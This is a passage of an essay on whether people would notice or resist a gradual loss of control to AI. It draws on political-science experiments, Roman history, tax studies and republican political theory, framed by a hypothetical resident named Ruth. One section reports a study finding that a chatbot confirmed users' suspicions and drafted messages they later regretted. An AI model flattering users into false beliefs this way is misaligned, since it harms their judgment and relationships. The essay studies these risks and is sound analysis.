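| Mildest first | 1.37 | 18–19% |
| Mixed order | 1.43 | 18–19% |
| Most severe first | 1.81 | 18–19% |
| Controversial but democratic | 1.00 | 40% |

People were slower to vote for the governor's removal when the mildest action came first. After the first action, 30% of those who saw the mildest one had voted for removal, compared with 52% of those who saw the most severe. After two actions, the figures were 46% and about 68%. By the sixth action, the difference had disappeared, and 18 to 19% had still not voted for removal, whatever the order. Strong hostility toward the other party made people only slightly more likely to be in this group.

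A steady escalation also did not protect the governor better than a mixed order. The small difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance, although Yeung had expected escalation to work best. People apparently added up the governor's actions, or at least became surer of his intentions, instead of judging each action only against the one before.

Even if people do notice a gradual change, they can notice too late to reverse it. *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton 2022) cites a theoretical model by Luo and Przeworski in which a leader takes so many small steps that voters can no longer remove him by the time they understand what he is doing. In Yeung's experiment, the recall election remained available throughout. Ruth's city might not keep a comparable option, because taking decisions back from the system gets harder each year that officials retire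 and nobody replaces their skills.

The experiment probably also overstates how readily people would act. Voting against an imaginary governor has no real consequences, and 60% of the comparison group voted at least once to remove a governor who had merely been controversial. Yeung counted people as having turned against the governor the first time they voted for removal, regardless of their later answers. A better measure of the effect of the attacks on democracy is the difference of about 21 points between the 40% who stayed loyal in the comparison group and the 18 to 19% who did in the other groups.

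The steps in the experiment were also fairly large. In an earlier survey, people had rated each action's harm to democracy from 0 to 100, and the scores ranged from about 50 for the mildest to 68 for the most severe. Yeung therefore tested whether people respond to a series of moderately harmful actions, which is easier than noticing a series of almost harmless ones. The one-page summary that determined what happened to Ruth's bus route would score below 50.

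### Noticing the groundwork

Clayton tested whether people recognize a step that is harmful because of what it makes possible. In August 2022 she asked 2,914 Americans to consider a state legislature that had given itself the right to review the vote count and accept or reject election results. Another group read the same text and also learned that the ruling party then lost, alleged fraud with very little evidence, and threw out the result. A control group read about an action that did not threaten democracy.

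In the control group, 43.8% saw a threat to democracy, compared with 64.8% of those who read only about the new power and 75.1% of those who also read about its abuse. The new power alone therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the rise, and many people saw the danger before anyone had used the power. But 44.5% of those who read only about the new power supported it, compared with about a third of those who also read about its abuse. Some respondents evidently saw a danger but did not oppose it. Clayton also found that people worried less when politicians presented such a change as good for democracy.

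People notice attacks on some kinds of institutions more than others. For the conference paper *How Ordinary Citizens Detect and Evaluate Democratic Regression*, a researcher showed fictional news articles to samples of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, Denmark and Spain. The articles described gradual damage to elections, civil liberties or the rule of law in the reader's own country. Very preliminary results suggested that people could detect the damage, but mostly when it concerned elections. In *Democracy I like*, a survey experiment in Germany and Poland, people defended the institutions they considered important to democracy, whether or not theorists would agree.

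Both results give reason to doubt that the public would notice a loss of control to AI. Ruth still votes in honest elections, so the part of democracy that people watch most closely looks healthy. The change is in how councillors make decisions between elections, which few residents would call essential to democracy. A resident who did consider human judgment in government essential would be more likely to notice it disappear.

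*Democratic Transgressions Embedded in Reality* surveyed people twice in the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India. Support for undemocratic acts that had really happened was substantially higher than support for the hypothetical acts typical of earlier research, and it was easier to reduce. Experiments with imaginary politicians may therefore make the public look more vigilant and harder to persuade than it is.

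### Experiments that supply the facts

In all of these experiments on democracy, the researchers told people what had happened. Yeung's respondents read six impartial descriptions within minutes of one another, with no other news in between. A real voter would have to hear about each action, remember it three months later and connect it with the next. Yeung acknowledges this and assumes that a governor's opponents would remind voters of the actions during campaigns.

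His respondents also had one person to watch, and six actions by the same governor could lead them to ask what he was trying to do. In the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, many firms and offices take the steps without a common plan. A clinic buys scheduling software one year, and a planning department stops hiring analysts the next. Each decision might make sense by itself, and nobody would have a particular reason to list them together.

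Moore's Twitter users experienced the change without anyone showing them the sequence of steps, and they stopped remarking on it within a few years. When researchers showed people the sequence, as Yeung did, most responded. Temperature and politics differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but it suggests that people miss slow changes mainly because they lack a record that puts the steps side by side. The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose could become such a record for AI, if people saw and trusted them.

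### Augustus and the Roman Republic

Roman history is a long test of whether people notice gradual change. Under the Republic, citizens elected magistrates every year, and no one was supposed to hold supreme power for long. That system broke down in decades of civil war. Octavian, the adopted son of Julius Caesar, won the last of these wars in 31 BC. In 27 BC he formally handed the state back to the Senate and people and received the name Augustus. The Senate put him in charge of a group of provinces for ten years, and most of the army was stationed there.

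More changes followed over the next 25 years. In 23 BC Augustus gave up the consulship, the highest elected office, which he had held every year since 31. In exchange he received the powers of a tribune for life, including the right to veto other officials, without holding the office. He became chief priest in 12 BC. Consuls still took office each year, the Senate still met and citizens still voted. In the *Res Gestae*, his account of his career, Augustus wrote that he had no more official power than his colleagues in each office. When he died in AD 14, his stepson Tiberius took over.

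The historian Tacitus, writing about a century after Augustus died, described a shifting baseline. He wrote that Augustus gradually took over the functions of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws, while the titles of the offices stayed the same. By the end of the reign, the younger men had been born after Augustus's victory in 31 BC and most of the old men during the civil wars, and Tacitus asked how many people were left who had seen the Republic. Someone who was 20 when Caesar started the civil war in 49 BC would have been 82 when Augustus died.

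To a Roman who remembered the previous twenty years, the settlement of 27 BC that began Augustus's rule looked like a return to law. Those years had included civil war, Caesar's dictatorship and the killings of 43 BC, when Octavian, as Augustus was then known, and his allies published lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward. Octavian took his most severe steps first and milder ones later. Yeung's respondents punished a governor fastest when he acted in that order, but they could vote him out. Octavian survived the dangerous early years with the help of an army, and afterwards he benefited from the low standard he had set.

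Some people noticed Augustus's growing power anyway. Messalla Corvinus, a distinguished general, accepted the new post of city prefect in about 26 BC and resigned within days. According to a chronicle Jerome wrote some four centuries later, Messalla objected that the office was unfit for a community of citizens, though Tacitus wrote that he claimed not to know how to do the job. The geographer Strabo, who lived under Augustus, wrote that Rome had made Augustus lord of war and peace for life. Several groups plotted to kill Augustus, although their motives are hard to establish.

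The jurist Antistius Labeo is the clearest example of someone whose baseline did not move. A rival, Ateius Capito, complained in a letter that Labeo loved liberty too much and would accept nothing as valid unless he had read that old Roman law sanctioned it. Labeo was a boy or a young man when the Republic fell, so he can't have relied much on memory and instead compared the present with written records.

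It is harder to say how much ordinary Romans noticed, because nearly all surviving accounts come from educated and wealthy men. Romans did protest about things that affected them directly. In AD 9, members of the equestrian order, the wealthy class below the senators, publicly demanded the repeal of a law that penalized people for staying unmarried, and a new inheritance tax caused lasting anger. In AD 14, Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the people to the Senate. Tacitus wrote that the people complained only in idle talk about losing this right. Augustus had been deciding the most important contests for years by then, so they may have felt they were losing little.

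An earlier episode suggests that a crowd could see clearly who held power. The historian Cassius Dio writes that in 22 BC, after floods and a food shortage, people shut the senators inside their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless the senators made Augustus dictator. Augustus refused the title but took charge of the grain supply.

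## Whether comfortable people mind losing power

The argument that the public would never resist a slow loss of control to AI assumes that comfortable people would not mind losing power. People can notice a shift of power without minding it. The hungry crowd that tried to make Augustus dictator, for example, wanted him to have even more power. Under relative disempowerment, most people would keep their wealth and live much like Ruth, who has her dividend, her knee operation and her cheap taxi rides.

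Nobody has observed a whole society in that position, but researchers have studied parts of the situation. Some of their results support the assumption, and others count against it.

### Discontent by comparison

During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed American soldiers about promotion. Men in the Army Air Corps were promoted much faster than military policemen, yet they were more frustrated about promotion. Stouffer thought this was because airmen compared themselves with other airmen and knew many who had already been promoted. He coined the term relative deprivation for this feeling. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, stress that it includes anger and resentment as well as the judgment that one is worse off. They note that Stouffer never measured relative deprivation but inferred it afterwards.

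The theory gives a reason to think that a loss everyone shares would cause little anger. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that a small house satisfies its owner until somebody builds a palace beside it. If all the houses shrank together, no palace would appear. The economist Shlomo Yitzhaki proposed a measure of relative deprivation for incomes in 1979, and the same formula can describe influence. If *x* is a person's influence and *n* is the number of people, the deprivation of person *i* is

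D(i) = (1/n) × the sum, over everyone with more influence than *i*, of (x(j) − x(i))

Suppose Ruth and a neighbor have 2 units of influence each and a councillor has 10. Ruth's deprivation is 8/3. An AI system then takes half of everyone's influence, leaving them with 1, 1 and 5, and Ruth's deprivation falls to 4/3. By this measure she has less to resent after losing half her influence, because the gap between her and the councillor has shrunk from 8 units to 4.

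The calculation leaves out whoever gained the influence. If Ruth compared herself with the owners of the company that runs the city's system, she would see people with far more influence than she has. She might also compare herself with the AI, but nobody knows whether people would envy software. Smith and colleagues warn that a formula of this kind cannot show what people feel, because the researcher picks the comparison and real people may never make it.

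Even people who see a gap may not resent it. *Social movements and collective behavior* (da Costa, Páez and colleagues, 2023) says they must also care about what they lack and regard the process that deprived them as illegitimate. Ruth's council bought its system lawfully and nobody cheated her, so even if she came to care, she would have trouble seeing the process as illegitimate.

People who feel personally worse off than their peers tend to become apathetic or work on their own situation, while people who think their group gets less than it deserves are more likely to protest. Ruth feels neither kind of deprivation. *The haves and the have‐nots* describes a classification by the sociologist W. G. Runciman in which such people are "orthodox", meaning content with their status.

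Da Costa and colleagues pooled three meta-analyses and estimated a correlation of about 0.30 between relative deprivation and taking part in protests or social movements. Squaring that figure shows that the two share about 9% of their variation. Smith and colleagues' earlier estimate for collective behavior was only 0.15. It dropped to 0.08, or less than 1% of the variation, in studies that measured how large people thought the gap was but not how they felt about it. Ruth would learn the size of the gap from a published chart of AI's share of city decisions, but these figures suggest that few people would act on that knowledge alone.

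These correlations show that people who feel deprived protest somewhat more, but not that people with nobody to envy stay content, which the argument requires. People can also compare the present with their own past. Smith and colleagues describe a tradition in political science, associated with Ted Gurr's work around 1970, which holds that people become alienated and more willing to protest when their situation violates expectations they formed earlier. A loss that everyone shared could still provoke this comparison, especially in a society that lost influence quickly, since slow change gives people time to adjust their expectations.

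### Taxes, oil money and vigilance

Ruth pays little tax and receives a good deal of money. Political scientists have long suspected that this arrangement makes citizens less watchful, and they have tested the idea on countries that depend on oil revenue. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and concluded that oil and minerals do not cause authoritarian rule. Even if Ross is right, a lack of protest in an oil state may not come from comfort, because the ruler can spend the revenue on police as well as on benefits. Experiments with individual citizens can separate the effect of comfort from the effect of policing.

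In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Java that receives oil and gas money and large transfers from the central government. Some participants paid a simulated tax to the district and heard how much of its budget came from taxes, while others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. Paler then asked whether they wanted to monitor the budget and gave them postcards they could send to the district's leader.

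The tax made people about 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and about 6 points more likely to use the postcard to express dissatisfaction. It did not lead more people to send a postcard. The participants seem to have reacted to feeling that the budget was partly theirs.

Paler also gave some people in both groups facts about how the district really spent its money. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 points, and people in the windfall group cared as much about misused money as people in the tax group did. This is closely relevant to Ruth's case, because everyone shares the loss when windfall money is wasted, but nobody has less money of their own. Receiving untaxed money seems to have made the people of Blora less likely to look for such a loss, but they still minded it once somebody showed it to them. Researchers who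 reran Paler's code on the original data, without collecting new data, reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse* entry in an online atlas of replications.

A much larger experiment took place in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel studied a property tax campaign that the provincial government introduced in a random selection of the city's 356 neighborhoods. Collectors went door to door, registering owners and asking for payment. Only 11.6% of owners in those neighborhoods paid, against 0.1% elsewhere. Yet residents there were about 5 percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, and the effect showed no sign of fading over an average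 of eight months.

Owners who paid were no more likely to take part than owners who had registered but not paid. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best. People whom the government asks for money can refuse to pay until the roads improve, and one resident asked at a meeting why people should pay while erosion threatened their neighborhoods. Ruth has nothing comparable to withhold. If Weigel is right, some people in her position would stay quiet because they lack leverage, whatever they felt about losing influence.

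In Martin's laboratory experiments in Uganda, taxation made people 12% more willing to punish leaders, and 30% more willing among those with the most experience of paying taxes. Martin's explanation is that people tend to dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Suppose a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. If an official takes $10 of Ruth's earnings in tax and returns services worth $6, she is $4 below where she started, which feels like 8. If the official instead receives $10 from an oil company and gives her $6 of it, he still keeps $4, but she is $6 ahead and missing out on the rest feels like only 4. A dividend paid from AI profits would feel like the oil money.

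Loss aversion could also work against the argument from comfort. Ruth used to have some influence over her city, so by the same reasoning she should miss it more than someone who never had any, as long as she still thinks of it as hers.

In *Taxation without Representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues found no difference between taxes and windfalls when they ran identical experiments on large samples in Ghana and Uganda. About half of the participants signed petitions and donated money for scrutiny of public spending, and they were no more likely to do so for tax revenue than for oil money or foreign aid. The journal article on these experiments, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests this is because people in both countries already felt they owned all public money, and because value-added taxes hide what citizens pay. *Do Indirect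 Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that taxes people hardly see may create much less pressure on governments than direct taxes do.

The sense of ownership may therefore matter more than the tax bill. *Owning It* describes further experiments in the two countries, in which people who felt more ownership of public revenue made more demands for accountability. Alaska shows how strong that feeling can be in a rich place. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999 it asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, and more than 80% said no. These voters were comfortable and lightly taxed compared with people in other states, but they were still very alert to what the government did with the fund. However, they were also defending their dividend, and Ruth would have no such reason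 to object if the government never touched hers.

### People who hand their decisions to a chatbot

People never closely controlled tax or oil money, but some now hand AI systems decisions they used to make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of how this affects them. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two had helped write "Gradual Disempowerment".

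Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. The accompanying example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might not mislead her about the facts but pressure her into ranking growth above nature, which she would not have done herself. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but run out of time and submit a comment drafted by AI that misstates her position.

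A transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

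| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. If there were 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

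The distortions usually began with the users. Some brought a suspicion to the chatbot and asked it for confirmation, which it gave, sometimes in capital letters. Others asked it to judge their partners, or for the exact words to send them, and accepted its answers.

To learn whether users disliked being disempowered, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had evidently come to believe something false. The share was below average only when users had acted against their values or taken on judgments that were not their own.

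In one group of about 50 cases, people had used the AI's drafts or coaching to send messages to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some blamed the AI for making them do stupid things. In a similar group of about 50, people had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs. Some had ended relationships or lost money over these beliefs, but most still held them.

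People with regrets could compare the AI's words with what they would have said themselves, and they soon learned from a partner's anger or silence that the message had gone wrong. People who had adopted a false belief used that same belief to judge its results. However, the low ratings from people with regrets are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. The count would therefore mostly miss people who acted against their values and never realized it.

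### From single conversations to a society

High ratings for a flattering chatbot are weak evidence about whether a society would mind losing control, though they fit the idea that people enjoy giving it up. Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment leaves out political influence, so a person who sees the world accurately and acts on her own values doesn't meet it, even if she has no power to change her society. This describes Ruth. Every item in her briefing is true, and the letter about her bus route expresses her own view. Even a perfect version of their classifier could flag none of her conversations. Sharma and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment.

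The proposed link is indirect. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, but the teams' output poorly reflects the users' values, more and more of the economy and culture would drift from what people want. This could happen through millions of conversations that each seemed harmless.

The ratings may not be representative, because only some users rate conversations and they may differ from the rest. A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a chatbot that asked what she thought instead. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would miss any regret that a user felt later and never mentioned to Claude. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot, its users or the people who leave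 ratings had changed.

Claude's users also chose it and can stop using it, while residents who dislike the city's planning system cannot switch to another one. People often resent an arrangement more when they cannot leave it than when they chose it, so the approval ratings are a poor guide to how Ruth's neighbors would feel if they understood their position.

### Protests over a lost AI

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5 model and removed an older one, GPT-4o, from the menu in ChatGPT. Within hours, users who had built their work around GPT-4o or regarded it as a friend or partner protested on Reddit and other sites. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of those users protested again by organizing petitions.

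These users went through naming, blaming and claiming almost at once. Most were comfortable, and nobody had taken money from them. Their protest suggests that comfortable people can still object to what an AI company does.

But they had lost the AI itself, and most of them wanted it back. A few did object that a company could change something so important to them without asking, which is a complaint about power. If people in Ruth's city came to depend on their assistants in this way, a council that tried to take decisions back by switching systems off might face the first mass protest about AI, from people who wanted the systems kept on.

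### Paying to stay in charge

Some of the best evidence that people value control for its own sake comes from a laboratory experiment. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz gave participants the right to make a decision that affected their own earnings and another person's. Participants could keep the right or hand it to the other person. Whoever held it chose a project and how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but made success more likely.

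Each participant stated the lowest effort from the other person at which she would hand over the decision. At exactly that level, keeping control and giving it up must be equally attractive to her. Each option also amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Later, the researchers showed her the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each. The value she put on control itself is then

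value of control = certain sum for the gamble without control − certain sum for the gamble with control

A participant who cared only about money would have valued the two gambles equally. On average, participants valued the gamble without control about 17% more than the gamble with control, so they had been giving up that much to stay in charge. Most participants showed some preference for control.

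The participants would have lost only the decision itself by delegating, so this experiment comes closer than most to a painless loss of power. It also puts a rough limit on how strong the preference for control is. Ruth might refuse the city's system on principle if its decisions were worth 5% more to her than her own, but if they were worth 50% more, a preference as strong as the average participant's would be far too weak to make her refuse.

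But each participant in the experiment gave up sole control of a choice, whereas Ruth never had sole control of the bus network. In a city of 500,000 adults, her share of the decision was tiny, and she may have thought it worth little even before the council bought the software. The experimenters also asked participants outright whether they wanted to give the decision away, while nobody asked Ruth. People who would refuse to give up a right when asked may still not miss it if it lapses without anyone asking them.

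### Security and the wish for a say

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart expected comfort to make people more demanding. From the early 1970s, he argued that people who grow up poor or in danger put money and order first, while people who grow up secure take survival for granted and want freedom, self-expression and a voice. Surveys asked people to choose their two most important goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, protecting free speech, and giving people more say in important government decisions. Inglehart called people who chose free speech and more say "postmaterialists". In Western Europe around 1970, people who chose order and prices greatly outnumbered them. By the early 2000s the two groups were similar in size, mainly because younger generations had replaced older ones.

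If Inglehart is right, people who grew up with Ruth's dividend and never worried about rent would care more about their say in government than Ruth does, which is the opposite of what the argument from comfort predicts. But they would also have the lowest baseline, because they would never have seen a council decide anything without software. They might want a voice very much and believe that sending letters through an assistant gives them one.

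Critics have questioned whether the survey measures values at all. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the four goals include prices but not jobs. When unemployment rises and inflation falls, people worried about work have less reason to choose "fighting rising prices", and some then count as postmaterialists even though they feel less secure. This may explain part of the shift in the 1980s. Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued in 2016 that young people in rich democracies had become less attached to democracy than their elders, which is hard to reconcile with Inglehart's forecast. Critics replied that Foa and Mounk had counted only people who gave democracy the highest possible score, and that average scores showed a much smaller gap between generations.

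The surveys show that many secure people rank political voice highly when they have to choose. Unlike Bartling's experiment, the surveys concern power that people share. But none of the respondents had lost influence, so the surveys don't show whether people who value a voice would notice that theirs no longer had any effect.

### When threats become rare

Comfortable people may also find new things to object to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed participants dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. At first, about half of the dots came from the blue end. For some participants, the researchers then cut that share to 6%. These participants started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to stay consistent.

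The same thing happened with more serious judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected proposals they would have approved before. This suggests that the residents of Ruth's city, with no hunger or crime to worry about, might regard smaller wrongs as serious, including a council that never overrules its software.

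They would have to be looking for that wrong, though. Levari's participants knew they were supposed to find blue dots, while Ruth's neighbors might be watching for late taxis instead. In another experiment, the researchers made blue dots more common, and people's idea of blue became narrower. AI decisions would become more common in Ruth's city every year. If residents responded to them as Levari's participants responded to the dots, they would count fewer and fewer of them as intrusions.

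### Tocqueville's two predictions

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville is usually cited for the view that better conditions lead to revolt. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he observed that France had grown more prosperous in the decades before 1789, and that discontent was strongest in some of the regions where life had improved most. He argued that people put up with a hardship while it seems inevitable and find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it. Da Costa and colleagues attribute to him the claim that protest comes when conditions worsen after a period of improvement, but that is closer to a theory the sociologist James Davies published in 1962. The difference matters for Ruth, whose comforts may never decline. Tocqueville's argument doesn't require a decline, but it does require a hardship that people already feel.

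Sixteen years earlier, in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville had described a society without such hardship. He feared that democratic peoples might come under a mild, orderly power that looked after their needs, arranged their pleasures and spared them the trouble of thinking, all without tyrannizing anyone. Citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to elect their masters and then return to it, consoled that they had chosen their guardians.

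Hardly any of the modern evidence concerns a loss of power that is shared and painless, as this one is. Bartling's participants kept or gave up power individually, and most studies of relative deprivation deal with people who want something that others have. Paler's windfall group is a closer match, although its members learned of wasted money, not lost influence. They watched their government a little less but objected just as much once they had the facts. Tocqueville's citizens would also have the facts, since they could see who governed them, and he expected them to accept it, but he was forecasting and had no such country to observe. Whether their acceptance would settle the matter is a question for philosophers, who use the term "adaptive preference" for a want that people have adjusted to fit what is available.

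## Whether unfelt domination is a wrong

Ruth lives comfortably but has lost any real say over her city. She has no grievance, because she perceives no harm, though she may still have grounds for one. A man whose accountant is secretly stealing from him has grounds for a grievance even if he never looks at his bank statement. If Ruth is like him, she has been wronged, even though her city is calm. If she isn't, she has no wrong to discover, and her lack of protest is reasonable.

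The accountant took something his client wanted to keep, but Ruth has lost nothing that she misses. So anyone who thinks she has been wronged has to explain what is wrong with her situation without appealing to how it feels to her.

### The kindly master

Roman writers on freedom often used the example of a slave with a gentle master. The master never beats the slave and lets him do as he pleases, but the law allows the master to change his mind at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done much to revive this tradition, told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans being free meant having no "boss". He calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does.

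*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares this view with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. The last column applies each view to Ruth.

| View | What makes a choice unfree | Ruth's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Something prevents the option a person prefers | Free again once she prefers taxis to the bus |
| Berlin | Other people interfere with any of the options | Less free by one bus route |
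| Pettit | Another agent could interfere with any option at will | Unfree if anyone has such power over her |

Berlin had a strong objection to the first view: if only blocked preferences matter, a prisoner can free himself by learning to enjoy prison. He concluded that for a person to be free, all the doors in front of him must be open, including those he has no wish to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them, because anyone who needs the doorkeeper's permission depends on the doorkeeper's will. Pettit also counts misleading someone about an option as interfering with it. A company that could slant Ruth's news briefing whenever it liked would therefore dominate her even if every briefing so far had been honest.

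Ruth's contentment does not change this verdict. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A person who has no good reason to be afraid is free even if she is too timid to enjoy her freedom, and a person who defies a master is still under his power.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses two examples to show why many people find it unsatisfying to define freedom as only the absence of interference. Under that definition, a slave who learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side would become freer as his flattery improved. Colonists whose distant rulers rarely bothered to govern them would lose freedom if, after a successful revolt, their own government passed more laws than the empire had.

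Critics reply that the slave's real problem is risk. Suppose a kindly master has a 1% chance each year of turning cruel. The chance that he does so at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and anyone would want protection from that. These critics consider domination a confusing name for insecurity, and think a master who was certain never to turn cruel would do no wrong by keeping his power. Republicans answer that the aim should be to make him less of a master, which improving his character doesn't do. The two sides agree about nearly every real master, since none is certain to stay kind, but they disagree about a perfectly reliable one, which some people hope to build with AI.

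### Whether Ruth has a master

Pettit's theory does not fully cover gradual disempowerment. He holds that a choice is properly unfree only if it is subject to the control of another agent, either a person or a body such as a company. If the company that supplies the city's software can change the software's recommendations as it likes, Ruth has a master. She may also have one if the software itself has aims and can act on them. But if many organizations gradually hand over control, perhaps nobody could direct the result, in which case Ruth would have lost control without anyone gaining it.

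For Pettit, impersonal arrangements dominate people only insofar as they help some agents control others. He does not think people should resent every process that nobody steers, such as the drift of language. Ruth could still complain about her council, because Pettit says a state dominates its citizens unless they share equally in controlling how it makes its laws. People who lose a fair vote can put the result down to bad luck, provided the system was as responsive to them as to anyone else. Ruth received a courteous explanation for losing her bus, but neither she nor the council can independently check whether the system gave her interests any weight.

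According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that republicans should give up the ideal of non-domination and care instead about subordination, or being another person's inferior. On that view, a city run for the benefit of software owners is objectionable because the owners rank above everyone else. The objection would be much weaker if every resident had lost influence to a machine and no person ranked above the others.

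### The tale of the slave

In *The Tale of the Slave*, a passage from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine themselves as a slave in nine successive cases. At first a brutal master beats the slave on a whim. The master then becomes kinder, shares things out fairly and requires only three days' work a week. In the fifth case he lets his slaves take jobs in the city and send him three-sevenths of their wages. In the sixth he lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what this slave may do. They later let the slave join their debates, then cast a ballot that they open only if they tie, and finally vote along with everyone else. Nozick asks which step made this no longer the tale of a slave.

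He was attacking the democratic state. An introduction to his work from Essential Scholars (2023) explains that he thought collective decisions violate individual rights even when everyone has a say, because only the majority's choice takes effect. The last step illustrates his point because it doesn't change the outcome. An ordinary vote among 10,001 people also matters only when the other 10,000 tie. That would happen about once in 125 votes if each of them tossed a coin, and about once in 900 if each had a 51% chance of voting yes.

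On Pettit's account, the first four steps improve how the master treats the slave without reducing his power over him. In the fifth case the master can still call the slave back to the plantation or raise the payment. The later steps matter more because they begin to give the slave a share in control, although Pettit would also want laws protecting basic liberties from the majority. Nozick's question has no precise answer, but that doesn't make the first and last cases the same, just as a man who loses his hair one strand at a time goes bald even though no single strand makes the difference.

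Ruth's city could go through the tale's later steps in reverse while the treatment stayed kind. The council first asks a system for advice, then usually follows it, then loses the staff who could check the advice, and finally stops overriding the system, while Ruth continues to vote. The tale also suggests how to judge an unused power. In the eighth case, the others have never needed to open the slave's ballot, but it would decide the issue if they tied. The council has not overruled its system for six years, and its power to do so matters only if the council could still run the buses afterward.

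### Power that prevents complaints

The sociologist Steven Lukes thought that preventing a complaint could be an exercise of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he distinguished three dimensions of power. The first is winning an open disagreement, as when a mayor defeats the unions in a vote. The second is keeping an issue off the agenda, so that no vote takes place. The third is shaping what people believe and want, so that they accept their situation and have no complaint to raise. Lukes argued that the third is the most effective because there is no visible conflict to reveal it.

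To observe unfelt domination, a researcher has to find a complaint that people would have made but didn't. Matthew Crenson tried to do this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing Gary and East Chicago, neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution control law in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay largely to US Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy. East Chicago had several steel companies, none as powerful. US Steel did little to oppose a law, but its reputation was enough to discourage people from proposing one. When somebody raised the matter, its managers sympathized and avoided taking a side. Crenson also used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities and found that pollution tended to receive less attention where people thought industry was powerful.

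East Chicago serves as evidence of what Gary might have done without US Steel. The comparison also depends on an assumption about what Gary's residents wanted. Lukes assumed only that people would rather not be poisoned if they could avoid it without losing their jobs. Critics such as the political scientist Nelson Polsby replied that residents may well have believed clean air would mean losing their jobs and accepted the smoke for that reason. Crenson measured how much public attention the issue received, and that measure can't distinguish residents who accepted the smoke to keep their jobs from residents who had never thought of it as an injury.

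John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) follows the Clear Fork Valley, on the border between Tennessee and Kentucky, over about a century. A British-owned company bought up most of the land there in the late nineteenth century. Coal made money for the owners, while most residents stayed poor and seldom protested. Even when a reformer challenged the corrupt president of the miners' union in 1969, miners in the area voted heavily for the president, who was later convicted of ordering his challenger's murder.

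To show that this quiet was not consent, Gaventa studied how it had begun, compared the valley's miners with others who did rebel, and observed what people did when the pressure eased. He found that residents had fought at times and that employers and officials had defeated them, notably in the strikes of the early 1930s. He argued that, because of repeated defeats, people came to expect nothing and eventually stopped asking. When outside activists offered support in the early 1970s, residents organized over strip mining, land and the low taxes coal owners paid.

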